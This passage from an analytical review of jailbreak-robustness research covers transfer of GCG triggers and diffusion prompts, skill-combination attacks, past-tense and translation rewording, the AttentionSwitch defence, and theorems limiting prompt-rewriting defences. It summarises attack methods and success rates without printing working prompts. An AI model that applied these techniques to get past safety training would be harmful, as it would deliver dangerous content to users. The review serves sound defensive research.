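Robustness depended on both the search for perturbations and the training data. CAT stopped Best-of-N completely but failed against diffusion prompts. Training on diffusion prompts without perturbations protected against diffusion prompts but not Best-of-N, and only the combination resisted both attacks. In separate runs, increasing the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. The prompts also had to be effective. After training on the 16 least effective prompts for each behaviour, the attack still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 54% after training on one effective prompt.

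However, DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from its results against one attack, which uses the same diffusion method as its training data. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as CAT. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense requests and translation as typical gaps in coverage, but they tested DAT on neither. The results are good evidence that training on one kind of prompt protects against other prompts of that kind, as fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests had already shown, but they do not establish that prompts from one diffusion model can represent the rest of language.

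### Weaknesses that models share

If poor coverage is the problem, models trained on similar text should fail on similar prompts. Hu and colleagues call a prompt "data-specific" if a harmful reply would be likely to follow it in natural language, and "model-specific" if it exploits the quirks of a single model. They class GCG strings as model-specific. Their diffusion prompts, made for Llama 3 8B, worked on five other models much more often than GCG strings or Best-of-N prompts did, although two of the five were hardened versions of Llama 3 8B.

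GCG's inventors had found that some of its strings also worked on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open models. They searched for strings, which they call triggers, for up to 24 hours each, then measured how much a trigger raised the share of harmful replies compared with the plain request. Triggers made for the models in the original study had no effect on three models, including Llama 2 7B. Triggers made for Llama 2 7B did not work on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa.

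This does not prove that transferable triggers are rare, because the search often failed even on the model it targeted. Triggers made for Llama 2 13B raised that model's share of harmful replies by only four percentage points on average. Meade and colleagues did, however, reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they later published the study under a more cautious title, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

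They also found that models that refuse plain requests almost equally well can differ greatly in robustness. They fine-tuned a base model on conversations that included replies from the Llama 2 7B chat model. On five sets of unsafe requests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies 0.2% of the time and the chat model never did. But GCG found effective triggers for the fine-tuned model within a few steps, while the chat model was much harder to break. In general, models that had learned to refuse from example replies were more vulnerable than models trained on preferences between replies. The two groups also differed in their data and developers, so the type of training may not be the only cause.

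Jailbreaks in a wider range of styles transfer more predictably. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and ran all 10,329 prompts on 20 open models. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and used the average harmfulness score to measure the jailbreak's strength.

One study compared pairs of models by giving both models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recording a hidden activation for each prompt. For each model, it then listed the 100 prompts whose activations were closest to each prompt's. Two models are similar if these lists overlap, meaning that they treat the same prompts as alike. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, though some dissimilar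 pairs had strong transfer.

A second experiment tested whether similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training, and used none of the other model's replies to harmful requests. For one pair of models, this raised the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator, both the fixed ones and GCG strings optimised on it, then worked better on the model it had imitated.

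Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalise. Their experiment is good evidence that similar representations make jailbreaks transfer, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Models that represent text in similar ways may also generalise their refusal training in similar ways, and so fail on the same jailbreaks. Under either explanation, a defence trained only on the quirks of one model should do little against attacks that work on many. MixAT's training included GCG strings, yet diffusion prompts still succeeded on 77% of requests, which fits this prediction.

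### New attacks from old parts

A more hopeful explanation is the "Adversarial Déjà Vu" hypothesis, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Under this hypothesis, new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier attacks, such as adopting a role, changing the language or splitting up a request. If so, developers could collect the known skills and train models on many combinations of them, without having to predict every future attack.

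Training on known attacks might also fail because attacks can be combined in so many ways. With 20 skills, there are 20 attacks that use one skill, 190 that use two and 1,140 that use three. A developer who trains on each skill separately has covered 20 of these 1,350 attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that attacks which fail individually can succeed together because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. This could explain why OpenAI's o3 failed on some combined attacks in the joint exercise with Anthropic.

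A new jailbreak is easy to describe in terms of old skills once it has appeared, especially if the list of skills is long and loosely worded. A fair test would train a model only on skills known before a cutoff date and measure how well it resists attacks invented later. The test would also need a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary attack prompts, since any larger and more varied training set might help. The hypothesis would fail if later attacks succeeded equally often against both models.

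### Safety training that covers less than ability

An older explanation concerns the order of training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) identified two ways safety training fails. In mismatched generalisation, a model learns abilities from a vast body of text and then learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, so it can understand a request in a rare language or unusual format that the refusal examples never covered. With competing objectives, the refusal training applies but conflicts with another goal. For example, a prompt may dictate how the reply should begin. This instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions.

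If mismatched generalisation is the cause, a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways unless its safety data grows along with its abilities. This may be why GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. More safety data should then close the gap. If objectives compete, a model trained on more safety data should also refuse more harmless requests as it refuses more attacks. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense requests made it refuse more of both.

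The two causes are hard to tell apart in a particular failure because a role-play prompt, for example, may be both unfamiliar to the model and an appeal to its helpfulness. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this two-cause explanation as a prominent hypothesis and says the specific reasons for such failures are still poorly understood.

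Adversarial training may need more data than ordinary training even when the examples are representative. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple model of data and reports a similar gap on standard image datasets.

A small example shows how the gap can arise. Suppose each input is a list of 100,000 numbers, each equal to 1 in one class or −1 in the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. A classifier uses the numbers from one training example of the first class as weights, and classifies new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. It is right about 99.9% of the time, because the errors in so many weights largely cancel out on ordinary inputs.

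An attacker can exploit all those errors at once by shifting each number against the sign of its weight. A shift of about 0.12 per number flips a typical answer. If the classifier averages 100 training examples instead of using one, most of the noise disappears from the weights and the attacker needs a shift of about 0.86. Since one example was enough for ordinary accuracy, the other 99 mainly improved robustness.

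Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that no training algorithm or type of model could remove the gap in their setting. Later work found that the number of examples needed for robustness varies with the distribution they come from, according to *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of this research. Hu and colleagues cite the 2018 result as one reason why small sets of harmful prompts are inadequate. The analogy is reasonable, but the theorem concerns small numerical changes, and nobody has derived a similar figure for rewording a request.

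### A defence trained only on plain requests

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on no attacks can still resist many of them, which counts against the idea that robustness depends on covering many kinds of attack. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. While the model reads a prompt, a small controller multiplies the outputs of 20% of its attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, by factors between one fifth and five. Training determines which heads the controller adjusts and how strongly it adjusts them for a given prompt.

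The researchers trained the controller on only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, pairing the harmful ones with refusals and the harmless ones with the model's own normal replies. They tested five open models on 2,115 new harmful prompts spread evenly over nine kinds of attack, counting plain requests as one. These are the averages:

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused |
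|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 10.3% |
| GCG prompts only | 97.2% | 11.4% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| All three kinds | 96.6% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests alone was almost as good as training on all three kinds. It raised the rejection rate for PAIR's prompts from 49% to 94%, even though the controller was not trained on any jailbreaks. One plausible reason is that the models could already recognise most of these requests as harmful but did not always refuse them. The controller has only about ten thousand adjustable numbers, so it may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse instead of learning the style of particular attacks. This would count against a strong version of Angell and colleagues' view, since the models' representations evidently contained enough information to tell most of these attacks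 from harmless requests.

The result is a weaker counterexample than it appears from the averages. The undefended models already rejected between 43% and 87% of the attacks. Six of the nine kinds of attack searched for token strings, and none used translation, past-tense rewording or conversation, the changes that have most often defeated trained defences. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended models, its success rate rose from 6% to 18%. AttentionSwitch also does not search for worst cases, so the result does not show how ordinary adversarial training would generalise from plain requests. Still, the result shows that a defence can generalise beyond the wording of its training prompts, and that adding more kinds of attack to the training data does not always help.

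### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain failures are unavoidable. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider defences that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They represent the defence as a function D from prompts to prompts, and give each prompt x a score f(x) for how harmful the model's response would be. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. They proved, with a computer-checked proof, that D cannot have all three of these properties:

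- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It brings every prompt's score below τ.

The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. It follows that some borderline prompt z has a score of exactly τ and has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. The defence does not change those safe prompts, so by continuity it does not change z either.

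This basic result rules out very little. Suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x, and τ = 0.5. A defence could leave every number up to 0.5 unchanged and replace any larger x with 1 − x, so that 0.6 becomes 0.4. This defence is continuous and makes every prompt safe except 0.5. A defender could fix even that case by rewriting a few safe prompts near the threshold.

A stronger theorem shows that a whole region of prompts stays unsafe if a further condition holds. Let K be an upper bound on the factor by which D can stretch the distance between two prompts, and let ℓ be the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. At a distance d from z, the defence can lower a score by at most ℓ(K + 1)d. If the harm score rises faster than ℓ(K + 1) per unit of distance in some direction from z, prompts in that direction stay above the threshold. This condition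 cannot hold if the score can change equally fast in every direction. Bhatt and colleagues report that it held in both of the tested models that had an unsafe region.

Real prompts are separate strings of tokens, so they do not form a connected space. Bhatt and colleagues therefore extend the scores smoothly to the points in between, but a borderline point there may not match any text that someone could send. They also proved a version for finite sets of prompts, which shows only that a defence with the last two properties must sometimes map different prompts to the same one. A defender may be happy to do that with harmful requests.

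The theorems do not apply to adversarial training, which changes the model rather than the prompt. They also do not rule out filters that block a prompt outright, checks on the model's output, or human review.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on what training can achieve. Within the paper's framework, if a trained model still gives a behaviour a nonzero probability, some prompt can bring it out, and longer prompts can do so more reliably. To see why length might matter, suppose a model acts like a mixture of a well-behaved writer and a badly behaved one, with 0.1% of the weight on the second. If the second writer is twice as likely as the first to produce each sentence of a prompt, ten sentences raise the second writer's weight to about 51% and twenty raise it to 99.9%.

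On this account, training that makes harmful replies rarer without eliminating them leaves some attack possible. This fits the finding that unlimited perturbations still drew harmful replies from models trained with CAT. But the theorem does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, and a developer can limit prompt length. Nor does it rule out training that removes the behaviour altogether, though the unlearning experiments suggest this is difficult.
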